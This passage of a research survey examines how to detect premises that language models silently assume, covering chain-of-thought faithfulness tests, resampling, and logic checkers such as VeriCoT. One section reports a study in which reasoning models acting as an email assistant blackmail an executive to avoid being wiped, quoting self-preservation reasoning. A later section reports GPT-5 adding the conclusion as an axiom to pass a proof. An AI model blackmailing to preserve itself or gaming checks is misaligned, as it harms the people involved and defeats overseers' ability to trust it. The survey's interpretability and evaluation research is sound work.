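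| Not in time, or can't tell | Any answer | Any answer | The model can't reliably solve the complete problem, so the test shows little |

The first row doesn't show that the model was silent, so someone has to read the reasoning chain from the second version and check whether it mentions the length of the trip.

The stated premise should be the one that a model is likely to assume. *RealFin* points out that if a model's default matches a deleted condition, a test that uses the original answer key will count the unsupported answer as correct. In this test, the experimenter is looking for that match. The test works well for a short trip, but less well for cases like the missing payphone rate, where a model could invent many different numbers.

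Denying the premise also has to change the correct answer, so the experimenter must choose the example carefully. If every wumpus is a tumpus and Alex isn't a wumpus, Alex may or may not be a tumpus. Concluding that Alex isn't one is the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) lists as one of two invalid forms of conditional inference. The correct answer is therefore "can't tell" both when the experimenter omits the premise that Alex is a wumpus and when the experimenter denies it.

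A switch from "yes" to "can't tell" is still evidence that the model supplied the premise, but a switch from "yes" to "no" is harder to interpret because the model has also committed the fallacy. *Addressing Logical Fallacies In Scientific Reasoning From Large Language Models* (2025) found that models of up to 12 billion parameters still had trouble with this pattern. Adding "only wumpuses are tumpuses" to every version would avoid the problem, because it would then follow that Alex isn't a tumpus.

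The nearest published design is by Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*. They took sets of facts, rules and yes-or-no questions and made one version without a rule that the main argument needed and another with an added fact that contradicted the rest. GPT-4o scored 78.9% on the original problems, 81.8% with the rule removed and 56.0% with the contradictory fact added.

These figures can't show whether GPT-4o was supplying premises. They are separate averages, so they don't show how often the model gave the same answer to the same question across versions. The only possible answers were true and false, and Bao and colleagues adopted the convention that the correct answer to every contradictory problem was false. In their example of a failure, the premises are that A implies B, A is true and B is false. GPT-4o's response points out the conflict and then concludes B. This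 is a mistake under their convention, but B follows from the first two premises. In the three-way test, the denial should replace the original premise rather than be added to it, so that the model never has to choose between them.

### What else could produce the same pattern

If a model gives the same answer after a premise is removed, it may not have needed that premise. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, each of which gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language and asks for new translations. They removed one example from each puzzle, either at random or because it seemed to be the only source of a word that a question needed. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only one example contained *hoti* ("is"), and two questions required that word.

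The models were told to write "N/A" if the remaining examples weren't enough. Across 106 altered puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 21 that it had attempted in their original form, Gemini 3 Flash declined two and GPT-5.4 declined none. The 21 puzzles Claude declined were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so it wasn't declining mainly when something important was missing.

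On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored no lower on a version it had labelled unsolvable than on the original. In 14 of these, the two scores were the same, which Majmudar and Filatova take to mean that its outputs were identical. But the scores would also be the same if Gemini had got the affected questions wrong both times. Where it answered correctly, it may have reproduced the published solution from memory, drawn on related languages or inferred the missing word from parts of other words.

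Denying the premise would help to distinguish a model that remembers the answer from one that assumes the premise. An experimenter could replace the deleted Pali example with one in which *hoti* has a different meaning. A model that still translated it as "is" would probably be relying on memory. Newly generated problems would rule out remembered answers. For *TreeCut*, Ouyang (2025) generated word problems and removed a condition from each. GPT-4o gave unfounded answers in up to 61% of cases and o3-mini in up to 42%, depending on the type of problem. Those answers can't be memories of the original solution, though they could be mistakes rather than assumptions.

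Readers can also take an omission as a denial. If a timetable doesn't list a six o'clock train, we usually conclude that there isn't one, but we don't conclude that a letter's writer has no sister because the letter doesn't mention one. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) told models whether to treat missing information as unknown, as false, or as false only in certain areas. Accuracy ranged from 71% to almost 100% overall, and from 18% to 99% on the scenarios where the rule changed the correct answer. A model that treats omission as denial would fall in the fourth row of the table above, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had made a different assumption about the trip.

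Stating the rule in the prompt seems to work for strong models. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of reading "not" in rules that refer back to each other. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the main test correctly once the prompt named the reading. The open models did much worse, and for each one, more than half of the logically identical reorderings of the rules changed the answer. But telling a model to treat missing information as unknown also encourages it to look for gaps, which could remove the habit the experimenter wants to measure. It would be better to run the test both with and without the instruction.

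The denied version can also fail if the model overlooks the word "not", because its answer would stay the same and the test would wrongly suggest that the premise didn't matter. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When Claude Sonnet 5 had answered the original correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version about 40% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so about 52% of the time. These are strange questions, and a model may handle a denied premise better. Still, a denial that avoids "not", such as "The trip takes ninety minutes", is safer than "the trip does not take less than an hour".

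A harder problem is that denying a premise draws attention to it. A model that had never taken the trip's length into account might change its answer when told the trip took ninety minutes, which is the same result as if it had assumed a short trip. It could help to add a fourth version in which the user says they don't know how long the trip took. If the model still answers that Dana arrived in time, it is relying on a default even after the user has pointed out the gap. If it switches to "can't tell", it more likely overlooked the trip's length than assumed a short trip.

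Finally, a single changed answer could be due to chance. In Nakamura's audit, 36 of the 39 false alarms with GPT-4o came from outputs that varied between runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. An experimenter should therefore run each version many times and compare the rates. Suppose a model concludes that Dana arrived in time in 96 of 100 runs with a premise that the trip is short, in 90 with no premise about its length and in 10 with a premise that it is long. The drop from 90 to 10 would suggest that most of the 90 answers depended on assuming a short trip. The experimenter could then count how many of those 90 reasoning chains included that assumption.

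## Does removing a reasoning step show what the answer rests on?

Nakamura's audit changed the input and had the model write a new chain. In other tests, an experimenter deletes or alters a step in the chain itself, lets the model continue, and checks whether the answer changes. If the model in Dana's case had written "the trip takes about twenty minutes", we could delete that sentence and see whether the model still concluded that she arrived in time. But the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might write the sentence again.

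### Early tests of faithfulness

Researchers call a reasoning chain faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adopted this definition and ran four tests on a model with 175 billion parameters:

- Cut the chain short and ask for the answer immediately.
- Put a mistake in one step and let the model write the rest.
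- Reword the beginning and let the model write the rest.
- Replace the whole chain with dots.

The model's answers with the full chain differed from its answers without one on more than 60% of a set of algebra problems, but on fewer than 10% of the questions in three school science sets. The model already got 82% to 96% of those science questions right without a chain, so a chain was rarely necessary.

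In the same year, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether a chain includes everything that influences the answer. They arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and justified it without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

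Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the chain must include every critical factor, and the reasoning must be sound. Silent accommodation violates the third. Dana's chain leaves out the length of the trip, but it could still meet the first two requirements because the model may have used both times. Deleting steps mainly tests the first two requirements.

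### Idle steps and restored steps

If the answer stays the same after a deletion, the step may have been idle, or the model may have restored what was missing. Barez and colleagues give the example of deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain about the square root of 144. The model still answers 12, perhaps because it has memorised the fact. (They credit this example to Lanham and colleagues, but none of the four tests above deletes a single step.)

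von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, show how often models recover. They had nine open reasoning models continue their own chains after one of seven kinds of edit, including random characters, a passage from Wikipedia, a wrong step and an invented mathematical fact. The models usually still reached the right answer, but some edits more than tripled the length of the chain. The extra text suggests that the models were repairing the damage. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the damaged step was unnecessary. The researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so recovery may be less common on harder ones.

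### Resampling until the content is gone

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to distinguish idle steps from ones the model restores. They cut the chain just before a sentence and have the model continue from there. A program then looks for later sentences with a similar meaning. If it finds one, they cut the chain again at that point and resample. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives before it stops reappearing.

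They then measure the sentence's importance using only chains in which its content never returns:

importance++ = D(P_without ‖ P_with)

P_with is the distribution of final answers when the chain contains the sentence, and P_without is the distribution when nothing similar appears anywhere. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

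The sum runs over the possible answers a, and the result is 0 if the distributions are identical.

An example with invented figures shows why the restriction matters. Suppose we remove "the trip takes about twenty minutes" from Dana's chain and sample 100 continuations.

| Continuations | Number | Conclude "in time" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 100 | 95 |
| Sentence removed | 100 | 76 |
| Removed, but a short trip mentioned later | 70 | 67 |
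| Removed and never mentioned again | 30 | 9 |

The divergence is about 0.2 across all 100 continuations without the original sentence, which makes the sentence look fairly unimportant. It rises to about 1.5 when we count only the 30 in which a short trip never comes up.

Even the larger figure may not measure the premise's full effect. Nine of those 30 chains conclude that Dana was in time without mentioning the trip's length, which is what silent accommodation looks like. The measure counts the premise as absent from these nine, although the model may still be relying on it. The 30 chains may also differ in other ways. In some, the model may have pointed out that the trip's length was unknown, which could have changed the answer.

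### What the method found

Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant reads that an executive is having an affair and will soon wipe it. They took 20 chains from each of four open reasoning models, all ending in blackmail, and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove. Their content survived about one to four rounds, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. With a simpler measure that let removed content return later, all types of sentence looked about equally important.

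Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are probably rationalisations that don't drive the decision. This doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because the emails announcing the wipe are still in the prompt after the sentence is gone, and the model may act on them without writing about survival. The researchers acknowledge that their results aren't definitive, since they didn't examine the models' internal processing.

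### Handwritten edits

Many earlier tests inserted sentences that the model was unlikely to write itself. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with sentences the model had produced at that point in the chain. Both kinds expressed things like doubt or an ethical concern. The table shows how often the next few words continued as if nothing had been inserted.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths problems |
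|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's chain | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different chain | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Same model, same point in the chain | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the model ignored its own sentences least often. They also affected its final decision much more than the other insertions, whose effects were mostly near zero. In the maths problems, the model ignored its own sentences most often and the handwritten ones least often.

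A model's next words depend only on the text so far, so it would treat a handwritten sentence like an identical one of its own. The difference between handwritten and model-written sentences must come from what they say and how well they fit. A model wrote "However, that's speculative" in response to one of its own ideas, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. If we inserted "the trip may have been long" into Dana's chain and nothing changed, the sentence might have been a poor fit.

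### A hint that the chain never mentions

Macar and colleagues also studied how a hint can affect the answer without appearing in the chain. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions, running each one 100 times with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong, and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions for which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

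Macar and colleagues then moved the first sentence of that chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the chain they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model rechecks something, was 30% less common when the model had seen a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint shifts many small choices about what to recall and when to go back.

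Part of the increase is expected, because the researchers chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, and text that argues for B should make B more likely. Chains that reached B without a hint would be a useful comparison.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found a similar effect in three smaller models. They measured how much the probability of the hinted answer changed when they left the question without a hint but replaced the model's usual chain with one written after a hint:

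indirect effect = P(hinted answer | plain question, hinted chain) − P(hinted answer | plain question, plain chain)

With the professor hint, the effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three question sets, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such chains may be incomplete accounts of the reasoning without being false.

An unstated premise could work in the same way. A model that assumes the trip was short may compare four o'clock with five and never write "wait, how long did the trip take?" The premise would affect what the model checks without appearing in any single sentence. This is only an analogy. The professor's hint is in the prompt, so experimenters can remove it and compare the results. A premise that the model supplies itself isn't in the prompt, so they would have to state or deny it instead.

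Sampling more chains may also help, since a premise missing from one chain may appear in another. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains per question and, from those that reached the hinted answer, estimated the chance that at least one in a set of 16 would mention the professor. This chance was close to 90% for a small Gemma model and below 50% for the other two small models. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. The 90% figure may be too high. When the researchers checked their judge model's results by hand, only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and a set of 16 chains gives it 16 chances to flag a false one.

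### Content that is hard to remove

Much of the same team had introduced the basic resampling method a few months earlier in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to improve on tests that interrupt a chain of reasoning and force an immediate answer. Such tests can underrate a useful early step when the model also needs a later one, because its forced answers will be wrong until it reaches the later step. Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning before it answers.

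The method works less well when a sentence is overdetermined, meaning that the text before it leaves little room for anything else. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled a calculation, for example, the model often wrote nearly the same one again. They warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ in meaning from the original.

This problem is worse the more firmly a model takes a premise for granted, because fewer continuations omit it. If 97 of 100 continuations of Dana's chain include the premise that the trip was short, only three are left for measuring what happens without it.

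Two steps can also each be enough for the answer, so removing just one changes nothing. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't fully handle such cases. Besides resampling, they masked individual sentences so that the model couldn't draw on them later in the chain. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that masking tests only one sentence at a time, and proposes an alternative that can also learn from other interventions. It objects to resampling partly because of the computation required. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in a chain of that length would take more than 14,000 continuations.

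### Signs of importance inside the model

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the important steps in five open reasoning models' solutions to maths problems. They removed steps from a chain, asked for the answer immediately, and kept a removal only if the model still usually answered correctly. The model could not rewrite the missing steps, though it could have worked them out internally. The remaining steps made up 18% to 31% of the part of the chain needed to reach the answer.

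The researchers then trained classifiers on the models' activations while they processed each step. The classifiers distinguished important steps from removable ones about 80% of the time or more, compared with 50% for guessing. They used only the step and the text before it, so the activations contained information about a step's importance before the model wrote the steps that relied on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to judge from the text, was right at most 60% of the time. It may be hard to see from the text alone which steps an answer needs, which would also help explain why Madiraju's judges passed so many solutions with a deleted step.

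The task somewhat favoured the classifiers, because the labels came from a procedure that used the model's internal signals and the researchers left out steps of middling importance. They did also run a check with other labels. The labelling procedure was only slightly better than removing steps in random order. For GPT-OSS-20B on the larger set of problems, for example, it left 23.0% of the steps, while random removal left 26.2%. Random removal did better in one of the ten comparisons.

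These classifiers assess only steps that the model has written. Li and Gu's classifier comes closer to what we would need for Dana's case, because it detected from a model's activations that a question lacked information. But it didn't identify what the model had assumed in place of the missing information.

### Premises with no sentence to remove

Resampling can remove only what a model has expressed, and Dana's original chain contains no sentence about the length of her trip. We could delete each sentence in turn without removing that premise.

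Dana's return ticket is an intermediate case. The model did write "her return ticket is valid until seven", so we can delete that sentence. But if the model then writes "she can show her ticket at the gate", the new sentence also presupposes that she has a ticket, although its main point is different. A program that compares overall meaning might not count the two sentences as similar, and would then report that the presupposition is gone. To avoid this error, the program would have to check each new sentence for the presupposition.

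*Thought Anchors* gives an example of how an unwritten premise can be exposed. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so five of them make 20. It assumes, without saying so, that the first digit needs all four, which is true only if that digit is 8 or more. The first digit here is 6, which is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the number has 19 binary digits.

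Resampling showed that the chain's turning point was its thirteenth sentence, where the model began to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. This gave 19 digits, which conflicted with its earlier answer of 20. After checking its arithmetic, the model wrote that the first method had counted a leading zero. Resampling could identify the sentence that started the second method, but the conflict between the two answers exposed the missing premise.

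## Can a checker bring the unstated premises out?

The model in the base-16 example found its missing premise because a second method gave a different answer. Most chains use only one method, so no such conflict arises. A program can instead check whether each step follows and, when one doesn't, look for a premise that would make it follow. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. The system lists many premises that a reader would otherwise have to reconstruct. But the premise that repairs a step may not be the one the model relied on, and some premises can never appear on the list.

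### One gap, many premises

Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the example of someone who argues that you should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. If r is the prediction and u is the advice, r alone doesn't entail u, but r and the unstated premise r → u together do.

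Adding r → u makes the argument valid without explaining it. Anyone who doubts that the forecast is a reason to take an umbrella will also doubt r → u. The same repair works for every argument. Let Γ be the stated premises, C the conclusion and X a candidate for the missing premise:

Γ and X entail C if and only if X entails Γ → C

So every premise that fills the gap entails the conditional "if the stated premises are true, the conclusion is true", which makes this conditional the weakest premise that fills it. As in Dana's case, many stronger premises would also fill the gap, including the conclusion itself, and we can't tell from logic which one a speaker had in mind.

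Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, narrow the choice by making annotators identify a familiar pattern of argument, such as an appeal to authority, before they supply the missing premise. Their annotators worked on 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration. Agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was only 0.516, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pastor and Oostdijk also repeat a warning from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and colleagues that anyone who supplies another person's premise risks attacking a straw man. Supplying a premise in a model's reasoning chain similarly risks attributing to the model an assumption it never made.

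Still, there is good reason to try. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a study of Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly did not challenge contestable claims when the slogans implied them, but objected when pilot versions stated them.

### How VeriCoT checks a step

VeriCoT uses a language model to translate and the logic solver Z3 to check the logic. It goes through a chain in order and keeps a growing set of accepted formulas. For each step:

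1. The language model translates the step into a formula, F. If it can't, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable".
2. The solver checks whether the accepted formulas contradict F. If they do, the step is a "contradiction".
3. The solver checks whether they entail F. If they do, the step passes.
4. If they do neither, the language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that contradict the accepted formulas and joins the rest into one premise, P.
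5. A judge model can then assess P. This stage is optional. For a premise taken from a text, the judge decides whether the text supports it, and for a commonsense premise, whether it is acceptable.
6. The solver checks whether the accepted formulas and P entail F. If they do, VeriCoT accepts both P and F. If not, the step is "ungrounded".

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for benefits in 2023.

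| Step in the chain | Premise VeriCoT adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
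| Charlie qualifies | None needed | |

The second row is the kind of result we want. The chain went from a birth year to an age without stating a rule, and VeriCoT supplied one:

∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x))

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step follows.

This premise would not contradict the step if it had instead put Charlie's age at "at most 15", although Feng and colleagues write that it would. A person who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. To refute the step, the solver would also need a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one, which would make Charlie 17 or 18. Without a lower limit, the false step is only unsupported, and it could pass if the language model proposed a bad premise that entailed it.

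### What the pass rates measure

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (small logic puzzles), BioASQ (biomedical questions about research abstracts), and SARA (tax law). They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, for the translation. A chain passes if every step in it passes.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed, no generated premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
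| Chains that passed, with generated premises | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers, all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers, chains that passed with generated premises | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Commonsense premises the judge called necessary | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

The first two rows don't show how many chains rely on unstated premises. In the version without generated premises, a step that reports a fact or a rule only has to be consistent with the earlier steps, while a step that draws an inference has to follow from them. An inference can fail this test because it uses a rule that the user stated but the chain hadn't yet repeated. ProofWriter puzzles state the facts and rules their proofs need, although some also assume that anything unstated is false. Much of the 42-point gain there therefore probably comes from premises that were already in the problem. The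 other two sets depend more on outside knowledge, but the paper doesn't report how much of the gain comes from outside premises and how much from premises in the problem.

The judge's "necessary" can't mean strictly necessary either, since a weaker premise would nearly always be enough. For example, the rule about ages covers everybody, but the step requires it to hold only for Charlie. Even if "necessary" is read more loosely, the judge found about a fifth of the commonsense premises unnecessary. In one ProofWriter example, VeriCoT adds the premise that the mouse and the tiger are different animals, but none of the printed steps uses it.

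The same example shows why "ungrounded", the most common kind of failure, covers more than missing premises. According to one step in the chain, the mouse eating the tiger is the only case of one animal eating another. This is false, because the puzzle includes the premise that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT labeled the step ungrounded because it compares a step only with the formulas it has accepted so far, and it hadn't yet extracted the premise about the rabbit.

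When Feng and colleagues gave the model these error reports and let it rewrite its chain, VeriCoT's pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Pass rates for the version without generated premises rose much more, to 30.7%, 29.7% and 16.1%. That version adds no premises of its own, so the rewritten chains must have contained more of the premises their inferences needed, or fewer claims that needed support. The revised mouse chain, for example, dropped the false claim.

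### The checker accommodates too

Under Lewis's rule, the presupposition a remark needs takes effect unless somebody objects. VeriCoT treats a reasoning step in much the same way, accepting any premise that makes the step follow, as long as the premise contradicts nothing and the judge, if there is one, doesn't reject it. Unlike the model, VeriCoT writes the premise down, so the accommodation is visible. But the premise comes from the checker, and the model's chain of thought still doesn't state it.

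In one of the tax-law examples, one step is that a section of the tax code covers all agricultural labor. To support it, VeriCoT adds as common sense the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labor. The premise and the step have the same logical formula, so the step follows trivially and the solver's approval means little. Any step that contradicts nothing could pass the solver this way, and only the judge could stop it.

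Repeating the step is harmless when the question states it, as with Charlie's birth year. However, one version of the example gives the context only as "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob", which doesn't establish that Bob is his parent. This is probably an abbreviation, since the paper mentions elsewhere that Charlie is Bob's son. But if a user had written only the short version, Charlie's benefits would have depended on an unstated premise in the first step. The solver would have accepted that premise once the language model proposed it, and the judge would have had to detect that it wasn't in the question.

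If we ran VeriCoT on Dana's chain, it might well add that the trip took less than an hour. That would help a reader who hadn't thought about the trip. But the model may have assumed a twenty-minute trip, or never considered the trip at all. In the second case, the checker would justify a mistake.

A checker could still help find out what the model relied on. An experimenter has to guess a premise before testing the model with that premise stated, omitted and denied, and VeriCoT could provide the guess.

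### Why Charlie's existence is never on the list

To translate the first step, VeriCoT declares "charlie" as a constant of the sort "Person", where a sort is a category of things. It writes its formulas in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) requires that in every interpretation, each sort has at least one member, each constant stands for a member of its sort, and each function returns a value for every input. "Somebody is identical to Charlie" is therefore true in every interpretation. The solver would prove it without any premises, so VeriCoT would never need to add it as a missing premise.

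This is harmless in Charlie's case. But if a chain explained Mercury's orbit by the pull of Vulcan, the translator could declare "vulcan" as a constant, which would guarantee the planet's existence. In positive free logic, the same argument would need an explicit premise that Vulcan exists.

The language model's translation can also determine whether "all" implies "some", and so whether an existence premise appears on the list. If the model makes "unicorn" a sort, then "all unicorns are hairy" entails "some unicorn is hairy", because every sort has a member. If it makes "unicorn" a predicate that applies to animals, the inference fails unless VeriCoT adds the premise that there are unicorns.

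The requirement that functions always return a value hides another premise, that the person has already been born. Charlie must have an age in 1990, and the rule about ages makes it at most −15. When a function has no natural value, Lean assigns a fixed default, whereas Barrett and colleagues leave the value open and require solvers to consider every possibility. If a later step needed the premise that nobody's age is negative, and the language model wrote it for all people and all years, that premise would contradict the rule and VeriCoT would discard it.

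A biomedical example in the VeriCoT paper shows what can happen when nobody states that things exist. The question is whether connexin hemichannels, a type of channel in cell membranes, can be used to deliver drugs. The formulas for the revised chain include these premises:

- Channels of the type Cx43 let in both small molecules and macromolecules.
- All Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels.
- Any molecule that enters a connexin hemichannel weighs at most 1,000 daltons.
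- All macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

If there is even one Cx43 channel and one macromolecule, these premises contradict each other. They are consistent only because none of them states that both exist. The original chain failed because its last step included the claim that a macromolecule gets through such a channel, which exposed the conflict. The revised chain omits that claim, so the conflict stays hidden.

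The revised chain does end with the claim that some Cx43 channel can deliver drugs. The printed premises don't entail this, since they would all be true even if there were no Cx43 channels. The chain again moves from "all" to "some" without a premise that such channels exist. Feng and colleagues present the chain as successfully verified, so either the appendix leaves out a premise or the check was less strict than they describe.

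### Gaps that disappear in translation

A solver checks only the translated argument, so if the translator repairs the argument, the solver may not reveal that a premise was missing. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove the conclusion or its negation. When the models translated and proved in one pass, there was little sign that they changed the translation to get a proof. They usually reported that they couldn't find one.

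In a second setup, the models had to finish the translation before starting the proof. GPT-5 then added axioms that weren't in its translation in 107 of 909 runs. In the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it added the conclusion itself 59 times, general knowledge 17 times and something invented 13 times.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 handled the same unstated premise differently in one problem. A stated premise concerns winning at a place, and the conclusion concerns winning at an event held there. The proof needs a rule that whoever won at the place won at that event, which isn't always true because a place can host several events. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added it as an axiom, though it still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the event, even though it noted in its reasoning that this "would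 make the theorem trivial". Comparing GPT-5's translation with its proof reveals the extra axiom, but the same comparison reveals nothing for DeepSeek-R1 because its translation already contains the assumption.

Translators also correct mistakes that a checker should catch. In *FaithformBench* (2026), the researchers changed a correct step to read 2 × 54 = 118, and one model translated it into a theorem with the right answer, 108. Given a false step stating that a line segment is 12 units long, GPT-5.2 produced the theorem 12 = 12. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed the system's handling of students' proofs and judged it unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 of these 40 cases, the translator had fixed a student's small error.

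In legal reasoning, a strict solver can expose a missing premise by failing to derive a conclusion. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that language models often judged that a conclusion followed when the solver showed that it didn't. The solver couldn't derive it because the formulas lacked an assumption linking the premises to the conclusion. But the translations into formulas were also unreliable. One added things that the original text didn't contain, including obligations to return material.

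*Theoria* (2026) describes a stricter procedure than VeriCoT's. If a step relies on an assumption that isn't already in place, the proof has to introduce and justify that assumption in a separate step. Several judges then check the proof, and a "pedantry filter" screens their objections. A filter like this seems unavoidable, since readers don't want to see every premise, but it also determines whether an objection about the length of Dana's trip counts as pedantic.

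### Recovering premises from other people's arguments

In their 2026 umbrella paper, Feng and Hunter started with arguments that people wrote. They gave a language model the premise and claim of each argument, had it write one to three statements linking them, and translated everything into logic. Two phrases count as the same if a program rates their meanings as similar enough, so "walking" can match "moving". The table shows how often the system found that the claim followed in 250 arguments from each of two collections.

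| Linking premises | Short stories | Online debates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The collection's own | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The first row is surprising. These arguments are supposed to have a gap. One story, for example, goes from Jane teaching piano to Jane spending the morning with coffee and a book, without saying that none of her students had a lesson that day. A strict checker should accept almost none of these arguments without a linking premise, but this one accepted half of the stories. Its loose matching was already filling gaps without recording any premise. The collections' own premises, which annotators had marked as correct, barely helped. The generated premises may have done better partly because their wording leads towards the claim and gives the program more phrases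 to match.

In a follow-up paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) told the language model whether the premise supported or contradicted the claim before it wrote the links. The system then classified each pair as support, contradiction or neither. Its accuracy was 42.6% with no links, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with four, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Since the links were written to fit the right answer, the gain doesn't show that the system could find a missing premise without knowing the answer.

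One of their examples also shows how much two repairs can differ. The original argument is that landfills are a bad way to handle trash because they smell. One repair adds a single link, that odor is a negative environmental impact. The other adds a longer chain: odor is a sign of poor decomposition, and poor decomposition releases harmful gases that pollute the air and damage people's health. Someone who wrote the original argument might accept the first repair and never have thought of the second.

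Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system that rewrites whole arguments as lists of premises and a conclusion. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows, a judge model checks whether the list is faithful to the original, and the system revises the list until it passes both checks. For arguments whose premises aren't meant to guarantee the conclusion, the system adds the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." This is the trivial conditional, which makes any argument valid, so the system's 100% validity score isn't very informative. An earlier version also scored 100%, but the judge chose its reconstructions over the new ones in only 21% of comparisons. Prompting GPT-5.2 alone gave valid reconstructions 81% of the time, and the judge chose those in 49% of comparisons, so they were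 about as faithful as the new system's.

The new system checks for fallacies first and doesn't force an argument with a formal fallacy into a valid form. VeriCoT has no such stage, so given "if it's snowing, it's cold; it's cold; so it's snowing", it could try to add the premise that it always snows when it's cold, and would rely on the judge to reject it.

Ryu and colleagues used the system to reconstruct 3,175 arguments. About 41% of the premises were implicit. They trained small Qwen models on the reconstructions of non-fallacious arguments, and then on seven other tasks. One task was to choose the unstated premise that links a reason to a claim. The 4-billion-parameter model got 90.8% right, compared with 86.5% when trained on the task alone, and the 8-billion-parameter model got 92.6%, compared with 91.7%. Training on free-form analyses of arguments instead of reconstructions worked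 almost as well for the smaller model (90.2%), but lowered the larger model's score to 89.9%.

All seven tasks give the model the argument. A model could get better at finding a premise that someone else left out and still not mention the length of Dana's trip in its own reasoning.

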